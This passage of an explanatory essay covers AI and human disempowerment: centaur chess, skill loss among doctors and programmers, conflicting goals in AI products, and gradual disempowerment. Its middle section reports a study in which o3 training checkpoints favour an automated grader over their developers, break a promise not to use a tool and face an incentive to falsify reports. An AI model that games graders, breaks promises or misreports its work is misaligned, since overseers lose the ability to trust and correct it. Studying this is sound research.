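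Over those two decades the human's share of the work fell from most of it to very little, but the goal of winning remained the human's. The player entered the tournament to win, and the program looked for winning moves because its designers had built it to. This is a good counterexample to de Garis's assumption that a component that contributes almost nothing can't matter. Even the strongest program in the world would play badly if a father who wanted to lose to his daughter told it to.

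Tournaments in which players choose moves with a program's help are weak evidence about an AI with goals of its own, because the program's goals never differed from the player's. Competition also limited which goals a player could pursue. Someone who loved reckless sacrifices could overrule the program and play them, but he would lose to people who let it choose. By the later tournaments, players who cared about anything besides winning had to give up either that other goal or their chances of winning.

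### Loss of skill

People may get worse at tasks they leave to an AI. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues looked at four centers in Poland that had begun using AI in colonoscopies to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The centers used AI for only some patients, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without it in the three months before and after its introduction. In these colonoscopies, the doctors, who had each done more than 2,000, found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after.

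Three months is a surprisingly short time for experts to lose that much skill. The study was observational, and critics pointed out that the centers did many more colonoscopies after introducing AI, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed.

In a randomized experiment, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the AI scored 50 percent on a quiz afterward, compared with 67 percent for the others, and they weren't significantly faster. People who asked the AI to explain things did better than those who just had it write the code.

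Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill doesn't always disempower people. Most people can't navigate by the stars now that they have GPS, but they still get where they want to go. The skills that matter are the ones a person needs to check the AI. A doctor who has become worse at spotting adenomas wants to find them as much as ever, but she is less likely to notice when the AI misses one. If the AI's maker had tuned it to miss small adenomas to save insurers money, she might never find out.

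### Whose goals an AI product carries

An AI product can serve several parties at once. The user asks for something, the developer's policies limit what the AI will do, and the user's employer may have an interest too. According to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, Meta wanted AI agents to assist with 55 percent of code changes in some groups by the end of 2025. A programmer there who handed work to an agent may have done so more to meet her employer's target than because she preferred to.

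Training can also give a model a goal its developer didn't intend, because developers can't write their intentions directly into a model. In reinforcement learning, the reward often comes from an automated *grader* that scores the model's outputs. If the grader runs tests on code, a model whose goal is working code may behave identically to one whose only goal is a high score. As with the woman and her booking agent, we can tell them apart only when those goals conflict.

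In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created conflicts between what a model believed its grader preferred and what it believed OpenAI's leaders preferred. They used four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, none of which had received safety training, and trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned, for example, that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leaders preferred single ones, while another learned the reverse. If the two copies then wrote code differently, each following its supposed grader, the grader had more influence than the leaders.

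The researchers didn't just tell the model these things in a prompt, because it might have recognized a test. When they tried that, some models did recognize the test, and one wrote that it would side with users because graders would reward that.

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of the model sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with the leaders, the users or a fictional European law. When any two of those three conflicted with each other, how much the model favored one over the other changed comparatively little during training.

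A second experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, then faced a task it could finish only with that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of the model | Believed the grader wanted the task done and leaders wanted honesty | Believed the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
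| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

This is close to the intervention test. The late version clearly fails it from the developer's point of view, because its honesty depended mainly on whether it thought the grader rewarded honesty. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify reports.

The experiment covers only one training run of one model, and safety training might have changed the result, so it doesn't show how the o3 that people used would have behaved. Most of the tasks were short and simple. The rise was smaller and the evidence mixed on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. Training on false documents may also have changed more than the model's beliefs about who wanted what. The early version broke its promise less often after training on either set of documents than before, perhaps because both sets contained so much about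 honesty.

The method also measures only which of two parties has more influence, so it can't rule out a stronger third influence, such as OpenAI's written rules for its models. It doesn't show whether the model sought approval for its own sake or to avoid further changes to its goals. A model with the second motive would have no reason to keep pleasing graders that could no longer affect it.

Still, the result matters for merging, because an AI implant might carry goals that neither its user nor its maker chose.

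### Losing influence without a seizure of power

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI ever tried to take it. In their view, economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI fills more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve human interests. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies could ignore its citizens, as some oil-rich states do.

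These losses could reinforce one another. People who lost their wages would have less money to influence politics, and companies with few human employees could lobby for laws that made it easier to employ even fewer. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the economic part of this process to a point where people can no longer afford basic necessities, and classifies the whole process as unintentional.

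Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, add that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they have to compete with AI systems working alone. If those teams are more efficient than people working alone, but what they produce reflects human values less well, more and more of the economy's work could drift away from what people want, even though every team still has a person in it.

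The intervention test also applies to a society, at least in imagination. The test is whether the economy would change to suit people if they came to want shorter working hours or quieter cities. It does change to suit them now, though slowly and imperfectly, because they can spend, strike and vote. Kulveit and colleagues fear that all three would come to matter less.

Published criticism has focused on the argument's assumptions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume AI will progress without interruption while people gradually lose power. This objection is fair, because mass unemployment might well produce a political backlash that slowed AI down while people still had enough votes to do it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to adapt, and more and more human jobs to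 consist of controlling AI. The figures from Google are compatible with that picture so far, but they come from a period when people could still contribute something the AI lacked, and in chess that period lasted about 20 years.

People with loyal AI advisers might see the danger coming and still be unable to stop it. A factory owner whose AI warned her that replacing her staff would weaken workers everywhere might replace them anyway, because her competitors would replace theirs. Only a rule that bound all of them could remove that pressure. Ordinary chess tournaments have such a rule against computer help, so people still compete for titles and prize money decades after machines surpassed them. A limit on AI in business or war would be much harder to enforce, because no referee is accepted by every company and country, and a cheat could gain far more than a chess player could.
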